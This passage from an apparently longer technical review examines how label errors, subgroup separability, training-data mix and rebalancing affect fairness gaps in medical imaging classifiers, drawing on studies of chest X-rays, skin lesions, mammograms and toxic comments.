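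Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, found a similar effect within a single dataset. Their networks outlined faces in 30,000 photographs. The researchers left the men's training outlines intact and shrank a growing share of the women's. They then measured the distance between women and men in the representation with maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions match. The distance rose from 0.10 with intact outlines to 0.29 with all the women's outlines shrunk. The photographs stayed the same, so the change in the labels must have caused the increase.

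These experiments suggest another explanation for the correlations between encoding and error-rate gaps in the 2024 study by Yang and colleagues. If the labels are wrong more often for one group, a model that fits them closely will both encode the group and make more errors on it. The harm would then start with the wrong labels, and the encoding would be part of how they cause it. Removing the encoding would not necessarily help. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) mislabelled half of one group's ill patients and found little benefit from training that suppresses group information.

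### Separability or type of image?

The threshold of 0.9 in the main experiment also divides the datasets by image type. Every combination below it uses skin or retinal images, and every combination above it uses chest X-rays. The datasets also differ in how many of the mislabelled group's labels changed, as shown in the last column of this table, which is calculated from the published base rates.

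| Dataset | Separability | Images | Share of the group's labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (retina) | 0.64–0.81 | 420 | 5–8% |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 0.72–0.80 | 9,958 | 3–7% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin) | 0.89 | 16,012 | 3% |
| CheXpert (chest X-ray) | 0.92–0.98 | 127,118 | 23–24% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-ray) | 0.93–0.99 | 183,207 | 16–19% |

The last column varies so much because Jones and colleagues counted any disease as illness. By that definition, 91% of the images of women in CheXpert show illness, compared with 12% of those in HAM10000. Mislabelling 25% of the ill patients therefore changed about eight times as large a share of women's labels in CheXpert as in HAM10000.

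Using accuracy as the outcome adds to the problem. If a model's detection rate among ill women falls by 10 percentage points, its accuracy for women falls by 9 points in CheXpert but by only about 1 point in HAM10000. The HAM10000 test set is a tenth of the dataset, and a random tenth would contain only about 50 malignant images from women, so a 10-point fall in detection means about five more missed images. The experiment could easily have missed a real loss in the skin and retinal data, so the lack of a significant loss there fits the argument but is weak evidence for it.

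Comparisons within the X-rays are more informative, because the type of image stays the same. In MIMIC-CXR, the comparisons by age, race and sex even use the same images. In training runs with other rates of mislabelling, the order of the combinations stayed mostly the same, and the mislabelled group lost accuracy faster where separability was high. But separability ranges only from 0.92 to 0.99 across the six X-ray combinations, and their groups differ in size. Patients aged 60 and over make up 65% of MIMIC-CXR, and non-White patients make up 23%.

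Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, mislabelled one group at a time within a single chest X-ray collection, which also kept the collection's size fixed. Mislabelling one sex caused extra missed cases mainly in that sex, while mislabelling one age group also harmed neighbouring ages. This supports the argument, because a network can confuse a 59-year-old with a 61-year-old more easily than a woman with a man.

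### Scanner makers and random groups in mammography

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, compared separable and inseparable groups within one dataset. They trained networks to classify 192,090 mammograms as showing dense or non-dense breast tissue. Radiologists grade density from A (mostly fat) to D (very dense), and the researchers counted C and D as dense.

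The separable groups were images from three scanner makers: Hologic (89% of the images), GE (8%) and Fujifilm (3%). A network distinguished them perfectly (AUROC 1.00). For comparison, the researchers divided the same images at random into three equal groups, which a network could not distinguish (AUROC 0.50). In each experiment, they chose one group and relabelled 30% of its grade C patients as non-dense.

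They then examined the direction along which the networks' representations varied most. With correct labels, the images lay along it in order of density, from A to D, although the networks had learned only two classes. When one random group had wrong labels, the dense images of all three random groups moved towards the non-dense ones. When Fujifilm or GE had wrong labels, mainly that maker's dense images moved, which separated them from other dense images. Wrong labels for Hologic moved the dense images of all three makers.

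The Hologic result shows that mislabelling one group can harm others even when the groups are separable. Hologic supplied nearly nine tenths of the data, so its label errors affected what the network learned about dense tissue in general. The simple formula does not capture this because it treats the rules for separable groups as independent.

To turn scores into decisions, the researchers used separate validation images to choose a threshold at which 10% of the non-dense images would count as dense. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels that contained the same kind of errors as the training data. The table shows the share of dense images that the networks detected, judged by the correct labels.

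| Mislabelled maker | Validation labels | Fujifilm | GE | Hologic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | 92.3% | 91.4% | 91.5% |
| Fujifilm | Correct | 75.0% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| GE | Correct | 94.1% | 78.0% | 91.4% |
| Hologic | Correct | 93.8% | 94.3% | 89.8% |
| Fujifilm | Corrupted | 72.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| GE | Corrupted | 93.1% | 72.6% | 90.1% |
| Hologic | Corrupted | 84.4% | 82.8% | 51.8% |

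When the validation labels were correct, mislabelling Fujifilm or GE images worsened results almost only for that maker's images. Mislabelling one of the random groups changed almost nothing, and detection stayed at about 91% in all three. This fits the argument that label errors in an inseparable group lower all scores without changing their order, so a new threshold can undo the damage.

A shared threshold could not do the same for Fujifilm, since Hologic's images largely determined its value. Fujifilm's false positive rate also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%, which together with the lower detection rate suggests that its scores had shifted downwards. A separate threshold for Fujifilm might have recovered much of the loss in detection, but Stanley and colleagues did not test one.

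Lotfinia and colleagues found a similar pattern in chest X-ray models without deliberate mislabelling. The racial group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest detection rate. Wrong labels could produce this pattern, but so could differences in base rate between groups.

### Thresholds chosen with wrong labels

The largest loss in the mammography study came from the choice of threshold. When the Hologic images had wrong labels in both the training and validation data, the network detected 51.8% of the dense Hologic images. With correct validation labels, it detected 89.8%.

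If 30% of Hologic's grade C images are labeled "non-dense", they make up about 19% of all images with that label. A good network gives most of them high scores, so they count as false positives and would exceed the 10% limit on their own. To meet the limit, the threshold has to rise until many dense images fall below it. As a result, Hologic's actual false positive rate fell to 1.2% instead of the intended 10%.

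The same calculation gives about 8% for a random group, 2% for GE and 0.7% for Fujifilm. The damage follows the same order. With corrupted validation labels, detection fell from 91% to 83% in all three random groups, even though only one had wrong labels. For Fujifilm, the choice of validation labels made a difference of only about two points. How far the threshold moves depends on how many validation labels are wrong, and separability affects which groups lose most.

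A correctly labelled validation set can therefore repair most of the damage if the groups are inseparable or the mislabelled group is a large majority. It helps much less when the mislabelled group is small and separable, because even a well-chosen shared threshold is wrong for that group.

The study does not fully separate the effect of group size from that of separability. Its separable groups made up 3%, 8% and 89% of the data, while each random group made up a third. Random groups of the same sizes as the scanner-maker groups would have allowed a direct comparison. The groups were also either perfectly separable or not separable at all, whereas most patient groups lie in between.

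### Real label errors

The rate of deliberate errors is realistic for chest X-rays, but their concentration in one group may not be. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the labelling program had marked "No Finding" and agreed with 64.1% of those labels. If the program's other labels are right, this implies that roughly 14% of ill patients' images are labelled healthy, given the base rates in Jones and colleagues' version of the data. The "original" labels in the experiments therefore already contain many errors.

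The share of correct labels did not differ significantly between the sexes or between ethnic groups. It was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40, so the label program is more likely to create a gap between age groups than between sexes or ethnic groups. But the radiologist saw only the reports, so this check could not detect an illness that the doctor who wrote the report had overlooked.

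Agreement between doctors cannot rule out systematic labeling errors, because radiologists who all overlook the same illness in one group would still agree with one another. Mottez and colleagues found that radiologists disagreed about equally often on X-rays from different sexes and racial groups, and concluded that label noise probably contributes little to the gaps, but this reasoning applies only to random errors.

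Real label errors also tend to follow features of the image, which can create a gap between groups even if the model cannot recognise the group. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) studied networks that outline breast tumours in MRI scans. The dataset contains outlines drawn by experts and outlines drawn by another network, and the network's outlines were worse for younger women. The table shows the average overlap with the expert outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1.

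| Age group | Trained on expert outlines | Trained on machine outlines |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and under | 0.730 | 0.680 |
| Middle group | 0.733 | 0.713 |
| 55 and over | 0.770 | 0.746 |

All three groups did worse with the machine outlines, but the youngest group's performance fell the most. The gap between the best and worst groups grew by 66%, from 0.040 to 0.066. Yet the age groups overlapped almost completely in a two-dimensional map of the network's representation. If the groups were inseparable, random errors in the young women's outlines should have harmed all ages about equally.

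Differences in tumour size are a likely explanation. Tumours were on average 66% larger in the youngest group than in the oldest, and their size varied more. If the machine outlines are worse for large or unusual tumours, a network can learn those errors from the tumour alone. The errors would then affect young women more, because they have more such tumours. However, the two-dimensional map is only weak evidence that the network did not encode age, since a probe on the full representation might have detected it.

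### Testing against wrong labels

Wrong labels in the test set can hide the accuracy gap that wrong training labels create. In the example of separable groups, consider images with a true 0.6 probability of illness. The model calls them ill in group A and healthy in group B, so its accuracy is 60% in group A and 40% in group B, a gap of 20 points. If the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, the measured accuracy in group B rises to 55%, and the measured gap shrinks to 5 points.

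The measured gap can also be too large. When Parikh and colleagues tested the network trained on expert outlines of breast tumours, its age gap was 0.040 against expert outlines but 0.056 against machine-made ones. A statistically significant gap can also be inaccurate. *False Confidence* (2026) describes a study of neck-spine images in which machine-made test labels shrank the measured age gap but made the age difference statistically significant. The labels resembled the model's own output, which removed much of the random variation between images.

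In the experiment on faces, when the share of women's outlines that were too small rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the corrupted outlines fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, even though the gap measured against the correct outlines rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

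## Experiments that change each group's share of the training data

A model can also perform worse on a group because the training data contains too few examples of it. Rafferty and Rajan found that chest X-ray models did worst on the youngest and oldest patients, who were also under-represented in the training data. This does not show that under-representation caused the poor results, because very young and very old patients may be harder to diagnose. Even so, findings like this have made rebalancing the training data a standard remedy for unequal performance.

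Researchers can test this by training the same model many times on the same number of examples and changing only the share that comes from one group. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) calls this share the group's allocation.

### The best mix is often uneven

Rolf and colleagues varied the allocation in five datasets, one of them a collection of skin lesion images from the ISIC archive. They describe a group's loss, a measure of error that falls as predictions improve, as

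loss ≈ σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number. The first term shrinks only when examples from the group are added, the second shrinks when examples from any group are added, and δ stays the same. The group's share makes no difference if σ is zero, and only the group's own examples help it if τ is zero.

The formula also gives the mix with the lowest average loss over the whole population. If σ and p are the same for all groups, each group's share of the training data should be proportional to γ^(1/(p+1)), where γ is its share of the population. With p = 1 and two groups that make up 10% and 90% of patients, the training shares are in the ratio √0.1 to √0.9, or 1 to 3. The smaller group should therefore supply 25% of the training data, which is more than its share of patients but less than half.

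Using the skin images, Rolf and colleagues compared patients aged 55 and over with younger patients. Overall performance fell sharply when older patients supplied less than about a fifth of the training images, and changed little when their share was in the middle of the range. The fitted curves suggested that images from older patients improved performance on younger patients, but that images from younger patients did little to improve performance on older patients.

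Such curves are unreliable for planning data collection. In a test on book reviews, Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 reviews to choose the mix of two genres for a training set eight times as large. Over ten random draws of the pilot sample, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

The formula also assumes that extra data never hurts, which was false for the skin images. One contributing study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. Leaving SONIC out raised the AUROC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

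### The latent separation hypothesis

Fitting these curves requires training many models for every attribute. Alloula and colleagues propose predicting the result from a single trained model instead. Their December 2025 study, since revised, applies the same method to MIMIC-CXR, HAM10000 and Civil Comments.

Under the latent separation hypothesis, a group's share of the training data matters more when the groups lie further apart in the model's representation. If women with effusion and men with effusion lie in the same region, a boundary learned from men should also work for women. Otherwise, the model needs training examples from both men and women.

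They prove one part of this. Suppose a model's representation is fixed, and two different last layers are trained on top of it, using different mixes of the groups. Suppose also that, among test examples with the same true label, the total variation distance (TV) between the groups is at most ε. Then, for either group,

change in the group's balanced accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall balanced accuracy

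where both changes are absolute values. The proof has three steps:

1. The distribution of all ill patients is a mixture of the distributions of ill women and ill men. If women make up a share π of the ill patients, their distribution differs from the mixture by (1 − π) times the TV between women and men, which is at most ε.
2. A last layer divides the representation into an "ill" region and a "healthy" region. The share of ill women in the "ill" region is therefore within ε of the share of all ill patients there. The same holds for healthy patients, so the balanced accuracy for women is within ε of the overall figure.
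3. This is true of both last layers. Moving from women's accuracy under the first to women's accuracy under the second adds at most ε, the overall change, and ε again.

If ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy changes by 0.002, a typical variation in their X-ray experiments, women's balanced accuracy can change by at most 0.102. If women make up half of both the ill and the healthy test patients, the first step gives ε/2 instead of ε, and the limit falls to 0.052.

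The theorem guarantees a small effect when TV is small, but the effect can also be small when TV is large, because the groups may differ in ways that the last layer does not use. The proof applies to any two last layers on the same representation, even if their training sets contain the same mix of groups. For example, one layer could be trained on correct labels and the other on wrong labels. This fits the argument of Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker that wrong labels for one of two inseparable groups harm both groups equally.

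### Eleven mixes for each attribute

For each dataset, Alloula and colleagues trained a base model on a random subset, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on eleven sets of equal size. For sex, the first set contained no women, the second 10% women, and so on up to 100%. Three base models and three random draws of the data gave nine runs for each mix. The fine-tuning sets held 22,353 X-rays, 3,184 skin images or 24,000 comments.

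They first tried the method on the coloured digits, where the network trained to tell odd from even had separated high digits from low ones more than red from green. As the hypothesis predicts, removing red digits from the fine-tuning data hardly affected accuracy on red digits, but removing digits above five sharply reduced accuracy on those digits. Both pairs of groups had equal shares of the original training data, equal base rates and equal starting accuracy, so none of these can explain the difference. But this is an easy case, since a network that has learned only about low digits has no basis for classifying a seven as odd.

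For the real datasets, the table shows the slope of a straight line fitted to each group's performance against its share of the fine-tuning data, averaged over the two groups. A slope of 0.05 for balanced accuracy means that a group's balanced accuracy is about 5 points higher when it supplies all of the fine-tuning data than when it supplies none. The table gives separate slopes for fine-tuning the whole network and for fine-tuning only the last layer.

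| Dataset | Groups | Whole network: balanced accuracy | Whole network: AUROC | Last layer: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Image source | 0.129 | 0.077 | 0.020 |
| | Trunk / extremities | 0.082 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| | Sex | 0.058 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| | Age | 0.049 | 0.044 | −0.011 |
| | Random split | −0.010 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| Civil Comments | Sexual orientation mentioned / not | 0.094 | 0.089 | 0.000 |
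| | Race mentioned / not | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.004 |
| | Religion mentioned / not | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| | Gender mentioned / not | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| | Random split | 0.008 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Frontal / lateral view | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| | Portable / fixed scanner | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| | Lying down / upright | 0.013 | 0.003 | −0.002 |
| | Support devices present / absent | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
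| | Age | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| | Sex | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| | Language | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| | Race | −0.003 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| | Random split | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The true slope for the random splits is zero, so any slope measured for them is noise. For balanced accuracy under whole-network fine-tuning, their measured slopes are −0.010 in HAM10000 and 0.008 in Civil Comments. Slopes of about 0.01 in those two datasets are therefore hard to distinguish from noise. The X-ray slopes are more precise.

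For the X-rays, how staff took the image matters more than who the patient is. Image source also has the largest slope in the skin data. That slope might be steeper if each source were tested separately, because the analysis groups together the sources with the highest and lowest rates of malignancy (the Queensland practice and MoleMax) and compares them with the other two Vienna collections.

These slopes cover the whole range from 0% to 100%, and most real changes to a dataset are smaller. Raising women's share of the skin images from 30% to 50% would add only about 1 point to their accuracy if accuracy changed linearly with share. But the loss changed about twice as fast near the ends of the range as on average, so the first examples from a missing group help most.

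Changing the training mix had much less effect when only the last layer was trained. Training that layer can reweight existing features but cannot create new ones. For comments that mention sexual orientation, the balanced-accuracy slope fell from 0.094 to zero. The theorem strictly covers only a fixed representation, so it applies directly only to last-layer training, where the mix had less effect. However, Alloula and colleagues found that the distance between groups stayed roughly constant during whole-network fine-tuning, whatever the mix.

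### Results for foundation models

A hospital is more likely to adapt an existing foundation model than to train its own from scratch. Alloula and colleagues tested two foundation models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. They trained a new last layer for each model on 16,000 MIMIC-CXR images, varying each group's share of those images.

Both models separated images most strongly by view and machine, then by age, ethnicity and sex. They separated demographic groups more than the purpose-built effusion model did. Balancing the fine-tuning data by view or machine raised average accuracy for those groups by two to three points, but balancing by sex or race had little effect.

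Across attributes, the correlation between group separation and sensitivity to each group's share of the training data ranged from 0.60 to 0.95. It was 0.78 when the researchers also made small adjustments inside CheXagent. The order of the attributes was similar even though the foundation models had been trained on other data and for other purposes.

### Why the share of women hardly matters for effusion

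Sex is one of the easiest attributes to identify in a chest X-ray, with an AUROC of 0.986 in MIMIC-CXR. Yet an effusion model fine-tuned on men alone works almost as well for women as one fine-tuned on women alone.

The AUROC measures whether anything in the image reveals the patient's sex, and the outline of the breasts may be enough. But the share of women in the training data matters only if effusion has to be recognised differently in women. Fluid hides the same corner of the lung in both sexes, so a rule learned from men also works for women. Frontal and lateral views need different rules because the fluid appears in a different place in each.

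Sex is harder to identify in the skin images than in the X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.723, but its slope is larger, at 0.058 compared with 0.004. The subgroup separability of the raw images is therefore a poor guide to how much the mix matters. Dataset size may explain part of the difference, because the skin models had only a seventh as many fine-tuning images, and smaller training budgets made the X-ray models slightly more sensitive to the mix.

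The theorem does not fully explain the result for sex, because a disease model can also keep a good deal of information about sex. Mottez, Fay and colleagues predicted sex from a CheXpert disease model with an AUROC of 0.93. At any threshold, a probe's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most the TV, so an AUROC of 0.93 requires a TV between the sexes of at least 0.63. Twice that is more than 1, so the theorem would not limit the change in accuracy for such a model.

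Alloula and colleagues get much lower values because they average the TVs of the individual numbers, while the theorem needs the joint TV of all of them. Suppose a representation has 1,024 independent numbers, each with a TV of 0.05 and following a bell curve of the same width in both groups. The average TV is 0.05, but the joint TV is about 0.96. The difference will usually be smaller in real representations, because they contain many numbers that carry overlapping information. Still, the limits they calculate from the average are not guaranteed.

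The average may still be a useful predictor. If only a few of the 1,024 numbers carry information about sex, they hardly affect the average, and the last layer may also give them little weight. The theorem does not apply to the average, so its usefulness needs to be tested against data.

### Base rates as a rival explanation

Alloula and colleagues tested three other explanations for why some groups are more sensitive than others. For each, they correlated a property of the group with the slope of its loss.

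| Property of the group | MIMIC-CXR | HAM10000 | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the original training data | 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy of the base model | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Class imbalance | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.95 |

They reject all three because none works in every dataset. That is fair, but in Civil Comments two of them work about as well as latent separation. Comments that mention race or sexual orientation are unusual in several ways, and we can't tell from the data which one matters. The base model's accuracy on a group is also a statistically significant predictor in MIMIC-CXR, where groups with lower accuracy tended to gain more from a larger share of the training data.

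The difference in base rates between the two groups may be a better alternative explanation than the imbalance within each group. Comments that mention sexual orientation are toxic 26% of the time, compared with 11% for other comments. Fine-tuning only on comments that mention sexual orientation therefore trains the last layer to raise every score. This lowers the loss by making the probabilities more accurate for that group, but it doesn't change how the comments are ranked.

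The last-layer results are similar. For sexual orientation, the loss slope was −0.026, one of the steepest, while the slopes for balanced accuracy and AUROC were close to zero. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between the difference in base rates and the size of the loss slope is 0.97 across the five Civil Comments attributes and 0.80 across the ten MIMIC-CXR attributes. Groups with different base rates may also tend to lie further apart, even though latent separation is meant to exclude base rates.

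Base rates explain less when the whole network changes. The AUROC for comments about sexual orientation then has a slope of 0.089, which a uniform rise in scores cannot produce. In the X-rays, effusion rates differ more by support devices (22 points) than by view (10 points), but the slope for balanced accuracy is more than three times as large for view. In the skin images, lesions on the trunk and extremities have almost equal base rates, but the slope is still 0.082.

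That last case is also a problem for the latent separation hypothesis. Alloula and colleagues report that the two body locations are barely further apart than random groups, so under the hypothesis their shares of the training data should not have mattered. The skin data contain too few malignant test images to measure distances well, and noise could hide a real separation. But if so, the skin data cannot strongly support the hypothesis either.

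Each dataset contributes few points to the correlations. Including the random split, there are 11 attributes for the X-rays, six for the comments and five for the skin images. With five points, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Under whole-network fine-tuning and training from scratch, the correlations between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. A correlation of 0.33 would not be significant in any of the datasets.

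### Reducing the separation directly

To test whether separation causes the sensitivity, Alloula and colleagues trained X-ray models with a penalty on the distance between the groups' average representations. They calculated this distance separately for images with and without effusion. They trained these models for the five attributes with the greatest separation, such as view and scanner type, and then fine-tuned them on different mixes of the groups.

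| Training | TV | Overall accuracy | Change in group accuracy across mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.995 | 0.794 | 0.010 |
| With the penalty | 0.870 | 0.737 | 0.000 |

The penalty removed the sensitivity, which supports a causal link. But the sensitivity was only 1 point, and overall accuracy fell by almost 6 points. A model that has lost useful features may respond less to any change in its last layer. A penalty that lowered accuracy as much without bringing the groups closer together would have tested this.

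The TV values are also puzzling. Elsewhere in the paper, the calculated limit on accuracy changes is below 0.25 for most groups outside the skin data. That implies TVs of about 0.12 or less, so the two sets of values can hardly be on the same scale. If 0.870 is right, the theorem allows accuracy to change by up to 1.74. Accuracy cannot change by more than 1, so the theorem cannot explain why the sensitivity disappeared. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

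### When another group's data works as well or better

Training on one group and testing on another can have a different effect from doing the reverse, even though the distance between the groups is the same in both directions. *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex* (Čevora, Glocker and Bai, 2024) gives a clear example from networks that outline organs in abdominal CT scans. The researchers trained each network on one sex only and measured how well its outlines overlapped with the reference outlines for both sexes.

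In one dataset, networks trained on women outlined men's kidneys about 6% worse than networks trained on men did. The networks trained on men also did better on women's kidneys, by 2% to 4%. In a second dataset, their advantage on women's left kidneys was 1.25%, which was statistically significant.

Čevora and colleagues suggest that variety in the training scans matters more than matching the patients' sex. In the first dataset, kidney volumes had a standard deviation of 80 ml in men and 69 ml in women, so the men's scans gave the networks a wider range of shapes to train on. If this is right, the best training data for a group may come partly from outside it. A measure based only on the distance between groups would not detect this. The averaged slopes of Alloula and colleagues would not detect it either, because a gain for one group can cancel a loss for the other.

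The effect is also asymmetric in skin images, where a male majority in the training data favoured men but a female majority did not favour women. The ordinary model of Raumanns and colleagues did better on women than on men only when it was trained on women alone. These results and the slope of 0.058 for sex in HAM10000 both suggest that the mix of men and women matters more for skin lesions than for effusion.

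Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray Diagnosis?*, trained models on X-rays from CheXpert and the NIH, with women making up 0%, 50% or 100% of the training data. They used one image per patient so that people with dozens of X-rays would not dominate. The share of women strongly affected performance for some diseases, so the near-zero slope for effusion in MIMIC-CXR may not hold for other diseases.

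Each sex's share of the training data did not explain the performance gaps between men and women. For a collapsed lung, models tested on NIH images did better on men even when they had trained only on women, but in CheXpert they did better on women. If female anatomy made the condition harder to see, models should have done better on men in both datasets. Cropping out the lower part of the image, which contains the breasts, did not close the gaps.

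Weng and colleagues then tested each dataset's models on the other dataset's images. A large gap for collapsed lung appeared only on NIH images, whichever dataset the model was trained on. The cause is therefore probably in the NIH test images or their labels, so adding more women to the training set would not remove the gap.

### Adding patients from other hospitals

A hospital that wants more data from a small group often has to get it from elsewhere. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) simulated this with intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group at the first hospital.

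Increasing a group's share of the combined data did not reliably improve accuracy for that group. Neither the number of added patients from the group nor their similarity to the first hospital's patients predicted the change in accuracy. For Black patients, the best choice of added hospital raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 points, and the worst lowered it by 4.1.

The change in accuracy did follow the change in mean discrepancy, the difference between how often a model predicts the outcome in a group and how often the outcome occurs. This fits the evidence that base rates matter, but part of the relationship arises because error rate and mean discrepancy are calculated from the same mistakes, so they tend to rise and fall together. For example, if a model makes 30 false negatives and 10 false positives among 400 patients, its error rate is (30 + 10)/400, or 10%, and its mean discrepancy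 is (30 − 10)/400, or 5%.

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with MIMIC-IV, predicting deaths in hospital. Adding emergency patients to the training data for urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points and raised it for White patients by 1.6. But the urgent admissions included only 17 Black patients, so a drop of 4.2 points corresponds to less than one patient. The study is stronger evidence that rebalancing has unpredictable effects than that any particular source of data is harmful.

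### Balancing the wrong groups

Equalising the sizes of two groups does not remove a shortcut based on their different disease rates. In MIMIC-CXR, 35% of portable images and 11% of fixed-scanner images show effusion. A training set with equal numbers of each still has these rates, so a model can still use the type of scanner as evidence of effusion.

Joint balancing addresses this by making the label independent of the group. Each example gets the weight

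P(label) · P(group) / P(label, group)

About 22% of all images show effusion, so a portable image with effusion gets a weight of 0.22/0.35, or 0.63, and a fixed-scanner image with effusion gets 0.22/0.11, or 2. After weighting, the effusion rate is 22% among images from both machines.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, show when joint balancing works. They trained networks to tell low digits from high ones in images where the colour of a patch of noise usually matched the answer, then tested them on images where it did not. Balancing the training data jointly by colour and label raised accuracy in the worst combination of the two from 38% to 84%, and a probe could no longer recover the colour from the representation.

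Balancing failed when Schrouff and colleagues changed how the data were generated. When a second clue, a green cross, was also linked to the label, balancing by colour alone left accuracy in the worst group at 56%. When the digit itself helped determine the colour of the noise, accuracy in the worst group was zero. They conclude that before balancing the data, researchers need to know why a group and a label are linked, which the proportions alone do not reveal.

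Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested the common mistake of finding a gap between two groups and then rebalancing those same groups. In one experiment, they selected CheXpert images so that a pacemaker usually indicated whether the patient had effusion. This clue was right for 95% of the training images of one sex and 80% of the other, but it was useless in the test images. They built similar training sets from Civil Comments, photographs of faces and coloured digits.

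With both sexes weighted equally, the pacemaker is still a clue that predicts effusion correctly 87.5% of the time, and no other weighting of the sexes brings this below 80%. A model will therefore keep using the pacemaker. Weighting by pacemaker and effusion together removes most of the link between them. The table shows results for the pair of groups with the uneven clue, such as the two sexes in CheXpert, averaged over GroupDRO and resampling.

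| Groups used for rebalancing | Accuracy on the worse group | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The two groups themselves (e.g. men and women) | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Clue and label (e.g. pacemaker and effusion) | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Clue, label and group together | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Rebalancing the training data between men and women reduced the gap between them no more than rebalancing it between random groups did. Across 16 experiments with different datasets and methods, using the groups that showed the gap reduced overall performance in ten and had no effect in four. The researchers built the shortcut into the data, so these figures do not measure how often the problem occurs in practice.

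The design is based on a real case. An earlier team resampled men and women to close a gap between the sexes in a model's performance on chest X-ray diagnosis, but the gap remained. Later work found that chest drains and ECG wires were not equally common in men's and women's images, and that the model used them as signs of disease. When researchers balanced the test images for drains and wires, the model performed equally well on men and women.

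## Experiments that remove group information from a model

Rebalancing the training data only indirectly changes what a model encodes. Researchers can also change the representation itself, either by training the model not to encode group membership or by deleting that information afterwards. The distance penalty that Alloula and colleagues added to their X-ray models is one example. If group information causes unequal error rates, removing it should make the rates more equal.

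### The problem of different disease rates

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, argue that a representation without group information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. One of their examples is breast cancer, which is far more common in women than in men. If a probe can learn nothing about a patient's sex from a model's representations, then the representations have the same distribution in both sexes. The last layer computes its answer from the representation alone, so the model must flag the same share of men as of women.

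A perfect detector would flag many more women than men. Its outputs would therefore contain some information about the patient's sex, and so would its representation, even if the representation encoded only signs of cancer.

The same reasoning sets a minimum on errors. In the MIMIC-CXR data that Glocker and colleagues used, 27% of scans from White patients and 16% of scans from Black patients show effusion. Suppose a model has to flag the same share of both groups, say 20%. It must then miss an effusion in at least 7% of all White patients' scans and raise a false alarm in at least 4% of all Black patients' scans. These add up to 11 points, the difference between the two base rates, and no other shared rate gives a smaller total. Petersen and colleagues take the general result from earlier work by Zhao and Gordon:

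error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |base rate in A − base rate in B|

A weaker requirement is that representations match only among patients with the same true label, so that latent separation is zero. This allows different base rates and guarantees equalised odds. But a label such as "ill" covers both mild and severe disease. If ill patients in group A tend to have more severe disease than those in group B, the model can match the two groups only by giving some severely ill patients in A the same representation as less severely ill patients in B. To do this, it would have to recognise patients' groups and treat two patients with the same disease differently because of them.

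A model whose representations match across groups in one dataset may separate those groups at another hospital, where the patients differ. Developers can also pursue equal error rates directly, without matching representations, for example by choosing thresholds.

Petersen and colleagues see a possible advantage in encoding group information. A model that learns the physical differences relevant to a disease can place patients on a continuous scale, which may suit people who fit none of the usual categories. They object to removing all group information, but accept that reducing it somewhat may help if developers tune the method carefully.

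### When removal can improve accuracy

Researchers call training that suppresses group information fair representation learning. In their study of it, Jones and colleagues prove that it cannot both change what a model encodes and preserve accuracy if the test data resemble the training data. Applied to portable and fixed scanners, the proof goes like this:

1. If suppression removes scanner information, an ordinary model must have encoded it. An ideal model encodes only what helps it predict the training labels, so the scanner must help predict effusion in the training data, beyond what the lungs show.
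2. If suppression does no harm, the scanner must add nothing to the prediction of effusion in the test data.
3. Both cannot be true if the training and test data have the same distribution.

Suppression can therefore improve accuracy only if the link between group and label weakens or disappears when the model is used.

Real models do not meet the assumption in the first step. Glocker and colleagues could predict race from the features of a network with random weights, so some group information is present even though it does not help with any task. Removing it might do no harm, but it would not make an ideal classifier more accurate.

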